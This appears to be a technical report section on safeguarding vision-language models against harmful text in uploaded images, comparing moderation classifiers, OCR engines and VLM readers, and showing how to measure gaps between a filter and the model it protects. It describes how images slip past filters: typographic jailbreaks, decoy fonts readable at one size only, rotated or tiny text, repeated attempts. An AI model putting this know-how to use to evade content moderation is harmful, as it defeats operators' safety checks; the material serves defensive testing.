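Chi and colleagues compared the model with GPT-4o on Meta's own test set. They gave GPT-4o the same categories but no special training.

| Classifier | What it judged | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
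|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompt and image | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt and image | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Model's answer | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | Model's answer | 78.8% | 24.3% |

GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an example, and the researchers counted each refusal as "unsafe", which probably raised both its catch rate and its false positives. Llama Guard also had an advantage, because Meta had trained it on the same definitions of harm that the test used. The figures cover all kinds of harmful images, so they do not measure how often the model missed a request because it could not read the text.

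False positives matter more in use than they appear to in the table, because most uploads are harmless. Suppose members of the gardening forum upload 10,000 photos a day with questions for the assistant, and 100 of these requests break a rule. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard 3 Vision would catch 62 of them and wrongly flag about 515 others. Only 11% of its flags would be correct, compared with 89% in Meta's test, where about 40% of the prompts were harmful. GPT-4o would catch 84 but wrongly flag about 4,800, nearly half of all uploads.

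Catch rates also vary greatly between tests. Meta's documentation for the next version, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, reports that the model caught 41% of harmful answers to prompts with one image and 61% with several, with 9% false positives in both cases. The single-image rate was 10 points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's, so the older model caught only about 31% on this test, compared with 91.6% on the earlier one.

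The two tests must have used very different examples. The later one gave each category equal weight, but that can hardly explain such a drop, because the older model had done fairly well in every category before. An operator therefore cannot expect either figure to hold for its own users, and has to test the classifier on images like theirs.

Moderation models that take the image itself are affordable to run. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on one graphics processor. DeepInfra, which hosts the model, lists a price of $0.18 per million tokens on its page *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. If the image, the categories and the conversation came to 3,000 tokens, a million checks would cost $540.

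### Moderation services in late 2026

The main moderation services differ in which rules they apply to images and how much of the text in an image they check. Their makers do not always explain how the services read that text.

OpenAI launched its current moderation service in September 2024 with *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The classifier, omni-moderation, is free to developers. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and does not mention a separate OCR step. It can judge images, alone or with text, in only six categories, which cover violence, self-harm and most sexual content. At launch, OpenAI said it was working to support images in more categories.

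OpenAI's developer guide still lists hate, harassment and illicit advice as text-only categories in late 2026. An image sent without text scores 0 in those categories because the classifier does not check images for them, but software that compares scores with a threshold will treat the 0 as a clean result. A developer who wants to catch a screenshot of a request for illicit advice therefore still needs OCR to extract the words and pass them to the classifier as text.

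OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the model's accuracy by category, with scores from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. All the scores are for text, so they do not show how well the model judges images. OpenAI's documents on the model describe a service for other companies' applications, and do not show what OpenAI uses to screen images in ChatGPT.

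Meta publishes Llama Guard 4 for operators to run themselves. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that the software divides each image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a small copy of the whole picture. Meta mentions no OCR step. The classifier uses the same vision encoder as Meta's Llama 4 models, and Meta advises operators to give the classifier and the protected model images of the same resolution and shape. This prevents the classifier from losing small print that the protected model can still read, but the two may still read it differently.

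Llama Guard 4 judges a prompt and an image together, and Meta did not design it to judge an image alone. It could check questions to the gardening forum's assistant, but it is a poor fit for photos that members post without a question. It works best with English prompts and does not support AI-generated images.

Microsoft explains its use of OCR most clearly. *Multimodal Public Preview Blog* (Shao, 2024) announced a service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that analyses images and text together. A developer can send an image with up to 1,000 characters of accompanying text and choose whether to turn on OCR. With OCR on, according to Microsoft, the service analyses the detected text and the image at the same time. It returns severity scores for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Because the service reads the text in a separate step and then judges it with the image, a developer can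 get hate scores for a screenshot, which omni-moderation does not give for an image alone.

The Azure service recognises at most 1,000 characters in an image and cuts off the rest. The image filter in Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. Some part of the system must detect words to apply this limit, but AWS does not say whether it is a separate OCR engine.

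In English, 1,000 characters is about 170 words. On a page of 500 words, the Azure service would check about a third of the text and Bedrock a fifth, even if they read and classified that text perfectly. To cover the rest, an operator can divide text-heavy images into sections and check each one, or send the images to a person. Dividing them multiplies the number of checks, and Bedrock has a default limit of 25 images per second that customers cannot raise.

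Bedrock's image filter covers hate, insults, sexual content and violence. In four regions it also covers misconduct and prompt attacks, which are attempts to override a model's safety rules or the developer's instructions. Elsewhere, AWS offers a preview without those two categories. The same image may therefore get different checks depending on the region where the operator runs its software.

Google added image checks to Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and answers, much later, as a preview in June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026). Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the service as inspecting "visual content and text within images", which could mean a separate OCR step or a model that reads the image directly. Developers get these image checks only if they call Model Armor themselves. According to Google Cloud, when Model Armor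 runs as a built-in part of its other services, it checks only text, with one exception that also checks documents, so a company could have Model Armor switched on and still send every image to its VLM unchecked.

Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes a service that moderates images, alone or with text, and lists screenshots and images with embedded text as suitable inputs. This description also fits either design. The difference matters to an operator investigating a miss, because if the service returned its transcript, the operator could check whether it had read the words.

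### Checking the model's answer

An operator can also let the VLM respond and then run a text classifier on the answer. This works equally well whether the user typed the request, photographed it or wrote it in ornamental capitals.

Checking answers also did best in Chi and colleagues' test. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 91.6% of harmful answers, compared with 62.3% of harmful prompts, and flagged fewer harmless answers than harmless prompts. The two sets of examples were different, so the gap does not exactly measure the benefit of checking answers.

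The main drawback is delay. Many applications display an answer while the model is still generating it, but OpenAI returns moderation scores only after the answer is complete. A 600-token answer generated at 100 tokens per second would take six seconds. The operator can make the user wait that long, or show the text immediately and remove it if the classifier flags it. In May 2026, Google Cloud introduced a preview that checks text in chunks as it arrives. This shortens the wait, but a chunk may look harmless until the next one completes the instruction.

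The operator also pays to generate answers that the filter then blocks. Checking the prompt avoids this expense, but Meta points out that checking the answer lets the model respond safely to an unsafe request, so the user may get a warning or an offer of help instead of a block. In some of Meta's internal tests, for which it gives no figures, filtering prompts prevented more violations than filtering answers but also caused more refusals overall.

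False positives can occur even when the model behaves well. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content, so an operator that blocked every flagged answer would sometimes replace a careful refusal with an error message.

Checking the assistant's answers cannot protect people who see the uploaded image itself, such as the forum's members, who can read the painted board whatever the assistant says about it. A model that can send emails or buy things may also cause harm before it finishes its answer, so the operator has to check each action before the software carries it out.

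When a model responds with an image, the classifier also has to read any text in that image. Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TY=>0*, report that harmful text in AI-generated images withstood text filters, image filters and OCR detection. AWS already applies its image filter to model-generated images, but with the same 100-word limit.

### When the text is correct but incomplete

Sometimes a perfect transcript does not contain the violation. Suppose a member photographs a table of seedlings with price tags and asks the assistant for "a few cheerful lines to bring people along on Saturday". The OCR engine reads "£2" correctly on every tag. A text filter finds nothing forbidden in the tags or the question, and an image classifier detects only plants. The violation, a request for an advertisement, is clear only when the filter processes the photo and the question together.

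Here the filter needs one classifier that judges the picture, any text in it and the typed prompt together. Neither a second OCR engine nor a transcript from the protected VLM can help. Catching the FigStep variant that broke a request into harmless-looking fragments also requires this kind of classifier.

Judging an image and its accompanying message together can also prevent false alarms. If a member photographs a bag of compost with a SALE sticker and asks whether it is too old to use, a keyword filter will block the question. A classifier that also receives the question has evidence that it should be allowed.

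The classifier can combine only the inputs the operator sends. Llama Guard accepts a conversation with several turns, so it can connect a question with a photo from an earlier message. The Azure service takes one image and a short text. If the operator sends only the latest upload, the service cannot use what the user said about its purpose two messages earlier.

Even a classifier given the whole conversation may not have enough information to judge a request. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means, and sometimes the picture and the words don't make that clear. In such cases they recommend judging the model's answer, because it shows how the model interpreted the question.

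## OCR engines built as vision-language models, 2024–2026

Operators can now use a vision-language model (VLM) instead of a conventional OCR engine to produce transcripts for a text filter. According to Lee and colleagues, companies are increasingly making this switch for document processing. If the filter and the model it protects are both VLMs, they might read the same text and make the same mistakes, so the filter would no longer miss text that the model reads. The evidence so far only partly supports this.

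### From separate steps to generative OCR

Facebook's Rosetta used one network to find words in an image and another to read them. Generative OCR does both with a single model, which takes in the page and generates its text token by token. Sun and colleagues trace this approach to Donut (2022), which processed documents without a separate OCR step, and Nougat (2023), which converted scientific papers into marked-up text. GOT-OCR2.0 (2024) handled many kinds of text, including formulas and tables, with only 580 million parameters.

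Some later engines are general VLMs with extra training. The Allen Institute for AI developed olmOCR to extract text from PDFs for training language models. Its successor, olmOCR-2, started from the general VLM Qwen2.5-VL, according to *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), which compares OCR engines on editions of ancient Greek texts.

*PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) describes a much smaller VLM, with 900 million parameters. It still relies on a separate layout step to find the blocks of text before the VLM reads them. Wei, Sun and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek-OCR 2* that PaddleOCR-VL scored 92.9 out of 100 on OmniDocBench, a collection of varied document pages, while their own engine, which has no separate layout step, scored 91.1. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) transcribes text, locates it and answers questions about it. A single model of this kind could serve as both the filter's OCR engine and the protected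 VLM.

Developers also continue to improve conventional engines. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) presents one with 5 million parameters, 1/180 as many as PaddleOCR-VL, so running it on every upload takes much less compute.

Generative OCR makes different mistakes because each token depends on the picture and on the text the model has already written:

probability of a transcript = product of the probabilities of its tokens, given the picture and the earlier tokens

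Suppose the painter of the garden board wrote "PLNAT SALE". The shapes of the letters might favour "PLNAT" over "PLANT" by 20 to 1, but "PLANT" might be 1,000 times as common before "SALE". Together, these ratios make "PLANT" the more likely reading by 50 to 1. If the letters were sharp enough to favour "PLNAT" by 10,000 to 1, the model would copy the misspelling. A VLM makes a similar trade-off without calculating the two ratios separately. The less it can get from the picture, the more it relies on what usually comes next.

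### How DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page

*DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) proposed storing long texts as images to save computation. Its model represents a page with a small number of vision tokens and can reconstruct more than ten times as many text tokens from them.

Its successor uses the same compression ratio, and Wei and colleagues give the calculation. After the usual division into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a small network reduces their number by a factor of 16:

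vision tokens = (width × height) / (16² × 16)

A page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 256 vision tokens. On average, each token represents an area of 64 by 64 pixels, which can hold several letters of small print. If the page contains 2,500 text tokens, the compression is about tenfold.

DeepSeek-OCR 2 uses 256 tokens for an image and, for larger images, adds up to six close-up views of 144 tokens each, for a maximum of 1,120. Many of the other VLMs that Wei and colleagues list use more than 6,000 tokens on the same pages. The new version replaced part of the image encoder with a small language model. This and other changes raised the OmniDocBench score from 87.4 to 91.1.

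DeepSeek claimed 97% precision for the original engine at less than tenfold compression and about 60% at twentyfold. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) got similar results on 112 English pages in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* With 64 vision tokens, precision was 95.9% on pages of 600–700 text tokens and 58.7% on pages of 1,200–1,300. At this compression, the engine should still read a forbidden message in large letters, but it may misread the same message in a page of small print.

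When Liang and colleagues fitted more and more of a story into one image, every mode of the engine stopped producing correct text somewhere between 8,000 and 10,500 tokens. Before that point, the output contained repeated phrases, and in one case it was a single sentence describing the text as a placeholder, which a text classifier would not flag. An operator can avoid this failure by dividing dense images into sections.

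### Reading without help from language

Liang and colleagues tested how much DeepSeek-OCR relied on language by replacing the words on the pages with random strings of letters. They ran the same test on other engines. The table shows the precision of some of them.

| Engine | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR v5 (conventional) | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| MonkeyOCR, 3 billion parameters | 97.4% | 80.0% |
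| GOT-OCR | 98.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR with 256 vision tokens | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR with 64 vision tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |

PaddleOCR, which detects text in a separate step, read ordinary text slightly less well than most of the VLMs but lost far less accuracy on random letters. MinerU also has a separate detection step, but it scored below 10% on both kinds of text because its detector treated the whole page as a single box.

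Liang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes mostly from its knowledge of language. Tests with random letters may exaggerate this effect, because a decoder trained to write language may struggle to output a random string even if the encoder represents it well. When the researchers replaced words with absurd but pronounceable ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published", precision fell by 11 points with 64 tokens but by less than 1 point with 256. The random-letter result matters most for web addresses, usernames and coded slang.

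DeepSeek-OCR would also make a poor classifier of the text it reads. On four-choice questions about the pages, it answered correctly only about 20% of the time, and only 27.7% of the time even when given the correct text. A filter that uses it still needs a separate classification stage.

### Altered pages and runaway transcripts

Attackers could use the gradients of 2018's neural OCR engines to calculate changes to an image that would fool them. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues tested whether someone who could see only DeepSeek-OCR's output text could attack it too. Their software submitted slightly altered copies of a page, compared the transcripts and used the differences to choose further changes.

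For the formal pilot, an attack succeeded only if the transcript was not empty and its similarity to the original transcript was 0.05 or less. They calculated similarity as:

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both transcripts

None of the nine completed English pages met the threshold. Attempts to make the engine write a chosen text also failed, and the output did not change on the Chinese pages in the pilot.

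This is only weak evidence that the engine is safe to use in a filter. Under this threshold, an attack succeeds only if it destroys nearly the whole transcript, so a page that lost half its text would count as a failed attack. A keyword filter can fail when the engine loses one word.

The researchers saw much worse failures on DeepSeek's own demonstration pages, which they excluded from the pilot. One transcript grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the engine repeated a passage and copied parts of its own instructions. The similarity was 0.0571, so by the formula only about 1,000 characters still matched. Another transcript shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151, but the phrase the researchers wanted never appeared.

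These examples show what can happen, but not how often. The researchers had not yet finished the comparisons with random noise and ordinary compression, so it is also unclear how much of the damage came from their search rather than the engine's general instability.

A filter can detect a runaway transcript by its length or repeated phrases, then hold the image or send it to another engine. A transcript that stops early is harder to detect because the text before the cutoff may look normal.

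### Results by type of difficulty

VLMs and conventional OCR engines have different strengths, as do engines of the same kind. Which performs better depends on what makes the text hard to read.

Conventional engines read misspelt words on sharp pages more accurately than VLMs do, at least in English. Lee and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is like the character error rate but counts words. Altering about 5% of the characters raised it by at most 0.7 points for Tesseract and docTR, 3.4 points for VLMs specialised in OCR and 6.9 points for general VLMs. This ranking was less consistent in other languages. In Korean, replacing letters at random reduced Tesseract's accuracy more than that of any of the VLMs.

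Scrambling the letters in some words also led to more errors in the unaltered words on the same page. On clean English pages, Tesseract and Qwen3-VL-4B each misread 0.40% of words. On pages with scrambled words, Tesseract misread 0.57% of the unaltered words and Qwen3-VL-4B misread 2.93%. A misspelling in one part of an image can therefore make a VLM miss a correctly spelt forbidden word in another part, although this was uncommon.

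Gemini-3-Flash was about as robust as the conventional engines, measured by the change in word error rate. But Lee and colleagues calculated this change only from pages that a system processed successfully in every version. Gemini-3-Flash did so for 456 of the 500 English pages, and Tesseract for all 500. The failures included refusals and endless repetition. A moderation filter still has to decide what to do with such images.

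All ten systems in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* did well on clean pages, but with blur and low resolution, individual models differed more than the two types of engine did. At low resolution, DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate rose to 51.9%, while EasyOCR's stayed near 3% and the general Qwen models were similarly stable. The error rate of Unlimited-OCR, a newer specialised VLM, rose only from 3.2% to 4.5% at low resolution and to 6.1% with blur.

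*Hawkeye* (2026) reports that VLMs read text worse when it is less than about 20 pixels high in real scenes, but only below about 5 pixels in clean digital images. Blur and poor contrast probably explain the difference, so a test on screenshots can overstate how well a VLM reads photos of signs.

The conventional engine PaddleOCR did best on everyday documents in *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026), which measured the share of words that engines recovered from receipts and two collections of forms. PaddleOCR recovered 80% of the words on receipts and 96% and 75% on the forms, while the VLM dots.mocr recovered 78% on receipts and 50% and 73% on the forms. Tesseract recovered only 47% of the words on receipts, so an operator that replaced it with either of the others would recover many more.

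Results differed most on rotated text. The table shows the errors that *PP-OCRv5* reports for text in three unusual orientations. A value of 0 means the transcript is perfect, and a value near 1 means almost nothing in it is right.

| Engine | First orientation | Second orientation | Third orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.117 | 0.984 | 0.969 |
| EasyOCR | 0.970 | 0.926 | 0.997 |
| GOT-OCR | 0.562 | 0.097 | 0.966 |
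| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 0.273 | 0.067 | 0.721 |

Tesseract and EasyOCR had nearly the same average error over the whole test, 0.324 and 0.329, but in the first orientation Tesseract read most of the text and EasyOCR almost none. In the second, both conventional engines failed and both VLMs did well, so a filter using either conventional engine would miss much of the text that Qwen2-VL can read. In the third, every engine did badly. People can read rotated text by turning their heads, so they could read much of this text even though the filters and the VLMs would miss it.

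Decorative lettering remains harder than ordinary print even for newer engines. In its developers' test, PaddleOCR-VL had an error of 0.016 on printed English, 0.005 on vertical text and 0.165 on artistic fonts. It would probably read the vertical SATURDAY on the garden board but could misread the ornamental PLANT SALE.

### Why related readers might make the same mistakes

The best argument for convergence is that many of these engines were developed from the same models. If an operator uses olmOCR-2 to protect a model based on Qwen2.5-VL, the filter and the model started with the same parameters. Hawkeye is Qwen3-VL with further training. Even DeepSeek-OCR 2 initialized part of its encoder from a small Qwen language model, although that model was trained on text, not images.

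Training data can also carry mistakes from one model to another. Wei and colleagues describe DeepSeek-OCR 2 as a tool for producing training data for language models. A VLM trained on pictures paired with the engine's transcripts may learn to repeat the engine's errors. Training on the transcripts alone would have less effect on how the VLM reads pictures, but could still influence which words it expects.

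Steinberg and Gal found that models in the same family can also process text at similar layers. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B both have 36 layers, and removing text-related activity had a strong effect around layer 17 in both, even though the larger model represents each token with many more numbers.

Other families were quite different inside. InternVL3.5-4B also has 36 layers, but its text reading was most sensitive at layer 2. Removing text-related activity there lowered its accuracy on questions about the positions of objects from 69% to 25%. A similar intervention in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered that model's accuracy on the same questions only from 81.5% to 79.5%.

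A filter from one model family may therefore have weaknesses that a protected model from another family does not. But the study identified where models process text and did not identify which images they misread, and two models can fail on the same image for different reasons. It covered only models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and did not include DeepSeek-OCR, so specialised engines may work differently.

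### DecoyBench and the size of the image

Two copies of the same model can read different text in the same image if they receive it at different sizes. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example. Its benchmark, DecoyBench, has 300 images made with Decoy Font, which draws two letters in each position. Thin, sharp outlines form one text and soft shading forms the other. The two texts have the same number of words and the same length, about 17 characters on average.

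Ten people read the images, two for each fifth of the collection. They had unlimited time and could move closer to the screen or farther away. Six VLMs also transcribed every image: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model did this at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64, once with a simple request for all the text and once with an explanation that the image contained two texts. A reading counted only if it matched the whole text exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

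| Reader | Outlined text, 512×512 | Shaded text, 512×512 | Outlined text, 64×64 | Shaded text, 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Six VLMs, simple request | 80.3–98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |
| Six VLMs, explanation of the two texts | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

At the larger size, people read both texts in 96% of the images, while the models read the outlined text and almost never the shaded one. Explaining the layers to the models did not fix this. The Gemini models then returned nearly two texts per image on average, but the second was usually wrong. Sometimes a model found a few of the shaded letters and filled in the rest, but more often it produced a phrase unrelated to the shaded text. A filter that prompts a model for hidden text in this way may block an image because of words the model invented.

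Shrinking the image from 512 pixels to 64 reversed the result, and the models read the shaded text about as well as people did. Shrinking merges each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one, which removes the thin outlines but keeps the broader light and dark areas. The models could recognise these letters, but apparently not while the sharp outlines were also visible.

Suppose an image on the gardening forum has GREEN TIPS in outline and PLANT SALE in shading. A filter would probably read only GREEN TIPS from a large copy of the image, and the same model would read PLANT SALE from a small copy. If the filter and the assistant received different sizes, each would produce a complete, fluent transcript of a different text, with no sign of a mistake. Updating both to the same newer model might not help.

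Meta advises giving a classifier and the protected model images of the same size. This would remove the mismatch, but at the larger size both would still miss the shaded text that members can see. A filter could also read a 64-by-64 copy of each image and classify both transcripts. On these 300 images, every model read each text well at one of the two sizes. Reading the copy would take little computation because it contains few patches, but ordinary small print would be unreadable in it.

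It is unclear how often this would matter outside the benchmark. DecoyBench uses one style of one font, only in English, and İncidelen and colleagues did not test a conventional OCR engine or a complete filter. A conventional engine might behave differently because its black-and-white conversion could keep the outlines, the shading or parts of both. Few systems shrink whole pictures to 64 pixels. The researchers tested no intermediate sizes, so the size at which the models switch from one text to the other is unknown. Large pictures can shrink by the same factor of eight during normal processing, but the result would depend on letter size and how soft the shading is.

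In the human tests, each person saw images at both sizes, and the paper does not give the order. Someone who had already read the shaded text in a small copy might have found it more easily in the large one. Even so, a person who knows where to look can read it, while telling the models where to look hardly helped them.

### Differences in tiling, prompts and versions

Less extreme differences in image processing can also cause related models to read different text. DeepSeek-OCR 2 combines a view of the whole page with close-ups, while a general VLM may use several times as many tokens on the same page. Small print that one model can read in a close-up may be too small for the other. Uploading files of the same size to both models does not prevent this if each model's software then shrinks or divides the image differently.

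The request also affects how accurately a model transcribes text. On the same DecoyBench images, GPT-5.6 Luna transcribed the outlined text correctly 80.3% of the time after the simple request and 99.7% after the detailed one. A filter that asks only for a transcript may therefore miss text that an assistant would read when its user points to a particular part of the picture. Filtering a transcript written by the protected model itself has the same weakness.

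Models that started from the same parameters can read text differently after further training. *Hawkeye* reports better results than its Qwen base on small and noisy text, so a filter that used the base model could miss words that Hawkeye reads. Training can also change a model's tendency to correct misspelled words instead of transcribing them. In Lee and colleagues' test, 8% of PaddleOCR-VL's errors on scrambled words restored the original spelling, compared with 59% of olmOCR-2's.

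A new model version can reopen a gap between what the filter and the assistant read, even if both use models from Google. On Lee and colleagues' clean English pages, Gemini-2.5-Flash misread 1.70% of the words and Gemini-3-Flash misread 0.35%. If an operator moved the assistant to the newer model but left the older one in the filter, the assistant would read some words that the filter missed. Updating them together avoids this, but it does not correct the mistakes that both versions make.

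### How a shared reader changes the four cases

The invented example of 100 forbidden images shows what convergence can gain and lose. Suppose the operator replaces the filter's engine with the protected model and sends it the images in the same form. If it reads them identically both times, the totals become:

| | Conventional engine in the filter | Protected model also used in the filter |
|---|---|---|
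| Both read the text | 85 | 94 |
| Only the protected model reads it | 9 | 0 |
| Only the filter reads it | 5 | 0 |
| Neither reads it | 1 | 6 |

The reading gap disappears, and the filter now reads 94 images instead of 90. But neither system can now read the 5 images that only the old engine could read, so any of them that people can read are now in the shared blind spot.

The reading gap can also close because the assistant reads less. If the operator replaces the assistant with a cheaper model that has the same weaknesses as the conventional engine, both will read 90 images and miss the same 10. The gap again falls from 9% to zero, but the filter catches no more than before, and neither system can read the 9 images that made up the gap.

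The assistant is safer from written instructions in either case, but the forum's members may not be better protected. In the second case, they can still see the 10 advertisements the filter missed, and the assistant can no longer help detect 9 of them.

The operator can keep the conventional engine and add the protected model as a second reader. Together, the two would read 99 of the 100 images in this example. A second VLM from the same family would probably add less.

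## How the gap between filter and model is measured in 2026

An operator cannot learn the size of its own reading gap from published tests, because the gap depends on the exact engine, model, image sizes and uploads. The available guidance on testing AI models was not written for OCR-based filters. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, introduced draft practices for language models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, builds on that draft but leaves out attempts to break a system's safeguards, so an operator has to turn to research on adversarial attacks for those.

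### Separate tests for reading and classification

To test whether software reads the text in images, an operator puts harmless marker phrases, such as "copper kettle Thursday", in test images. A simple text comparison shows whether the software read the phrase, so nobody has to judge whether the phrase breaks a rule. If the operator tested its filter with forbidden requests instead, the test would mix reading the text with judging it, and staff would have to make and store harmful images.

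The test phrases should be hard for a VLM to guess, but they shouldn't be random letters, which VLMs copy poorly. Common words in an unlikely combination are a reasonable compromise, especially if they are about as long as the words the filter looks for. The images should resemble real uploads in lettering, languages and quality.

To test classification, the operator runs the classifier on typed messages that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. This shows how well it works with perfect transcripts. The operator can also add typical OCR errors from the marker transcripts to these messages and run the classifier again to see how many errors it tolerates.

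The operator can also use marker phrases to test the whole filter, by adding them to the forbidden list on a test copy and checking that the copy blocks the images. If the transcript is correct but the image still gets through, the fault is somewhere after OCR.

### The same file for both readers

The operator sends each test file through the normal upload process to both the filter and the model, and saves both transcripts. The two may still receive different images, because each may shrink or compress the file differently. On DecoyBench, changing only the image size made the same models read a different text. The operator should therefore save the resized image that the filter and the model each receive, or at least its dimensions. A company that hosts a model may resize images without the operator seeing the result, so the operator can log only the file it sent and the company's published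 limits.

PDFs need an extra check because they can store text separately from what appears on the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for instructions hidden in PDFs, notes that a detector that inspects only the stored text may miss words in the page image, while one that relies on OCR may miss hidden text in the file. The operator should log both the stored text and the page image.

A model's transcript may omit text that the model can still use. The operator can therefore ask for a transcript in one call and ask a question such as "Which day is on the sign?" in another, then count the relevant words as read if either answer contains them.

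Obeying text in an image is a poor test of whether a model read it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs that planned actions for household robots and image editors in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. Models with strong OCR often made little use of the signs and notes in a scene when choosing actions. A model that ignores an instruction in one test may still have read it, and could follow it when a user asks a different question.

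The operator has to decide in advance what counts as a correct reading and apply the same rule to the OCR filter and the model. Exact match suits a filter that uses a keyword list. If the filter uses a trained classifier, it is useful to add the character error rate, which distinguishes small misreadings from lost text.

A model can also give different answers to the same image. The International Network warns that this happens even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random choice, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. The operator can measure this by sending some images several times. If 3% of the results change between identical runs, a two-point difference between two versions of the filter is very little evidence that one is better.

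### A worked example

Suppose the gardening forum's operator makes 200 test images and people confirm that they can read all of them. The results fall into the four cases described at the start:

| | Filter reads the phrase | Filter misses the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reads the phrase** | 145 | 35 |
| **Model misses the phrase** | 5 | 15 |

The reading gap is 35 of 200 images, or 17.5%. To protect the assistant, the operator also needs to know how often the filter misses text that the assistant can read. The assistant read the text in 180 images, and the filter missed it in 35 of those, or 19.4%.

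Another 180 images would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range for a proportion p measured on n images:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 35/180, n = 180 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 14% to 26%, or roughly one image in seven to one in four.

Subtracting the filter's overall reading rate (75%) from the model's (90%) would again understate the gap, at 15 points. The error can be much larger, because the same two rates would result if the model read all 50 images that the filter missed, which would make the gap 25%. From the rates alone, the operator could tell only that the gap was between 15% and 25%.

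The average can also hide a serious weakness. If 20 of the 35 misses came from the 25 images in one style of lettering, the filter would miss at least 80% of the text in that style. A user who discovered the style could get past the filter most of the time.

Images in the same style tend to fail together, so the Wilson interval, which assumes that images are independent, may be too narrow. Generalised linear mixed models can account for this grouping. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 language models to show that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

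To estimate how well the whole filter works, the operator combines the results of the two tests. The filter reads 145 of the 180 images that the assistant can read, or 81%. If the classifier catches 85% of the forbidden messages in the labelled set, the whole filter would catch about 68% of forbidden requests in such images.

### Ordinary documents

An operator could reduce the misses by blocking every image that is hard to read, but this would also block many harmless ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore recommend that anyone testing a defence also report how it performs when nobody is attacking it. If the defence can reject inputs, they suggest plotting how its accuracy on ordinary inputs changes with the rejection threshold.

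The ordinary inputs for testing a filter should include receipts, screenshots, poor photocopies and watermarked photos. If the filter wrongly blocks 10 of 500 such images, the false positive rate is 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. On a forum with 10,000 similar harmless uploads a day, that interval would correspond to about 110 to 360 wrongly blocked images a day. The operator should repeat this test after every repair, using the same settings as in the reading test.

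### Users who can try again

An average error rate describes what happens to one image, but a user whose image the filter blocks can make another. If each new image has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one of 20 does:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

To keep this chance below 5%, the filter could miss at most about 0.26% of images, or one in 390. Few reading tests are large enough to measure such a low rate. Limiting attempts is easier. If the operator suspends an account after three blocked images, the chance that one gets through before the suspension is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, although the user may open another account.

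Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same file again may well give the same result, so the user has to change something. If the filter nearly always misses one style and reads all the others, the user's chances depend on finding that style. A user who can see which images the filter blocks learns from each attempt and may do better than the formula predicts.

A failure rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same kind of success under comparable conditions. They liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. An operator's single-attempt miss rate is not comparable to FigStep's attack success rate, because FigStep allowed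 five attempts and measured the model's answers.

### Why text-only output is not a defence

The attacks on neural OCR relied on gradients. An OCR step that returns only text is non-differentiable, meaning that an attacker cannot calculate gradients through the whole filter. A slight change to one pixel usually leaves the transcript the same, so the classifier's score does not change and the gradient is zero. Further changes may suddenly turn one letter into another and make the score jump, but the attacker gets no hint beforehand of which changes will do this.

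The engine still misreads the same images, and the attacker has lost only one way of finding them. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that it can lead practitioners to believe a model is robust when a more sophisticated attacker could still defeat it. *GenAttack* (2018) reports that an analysis of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients.

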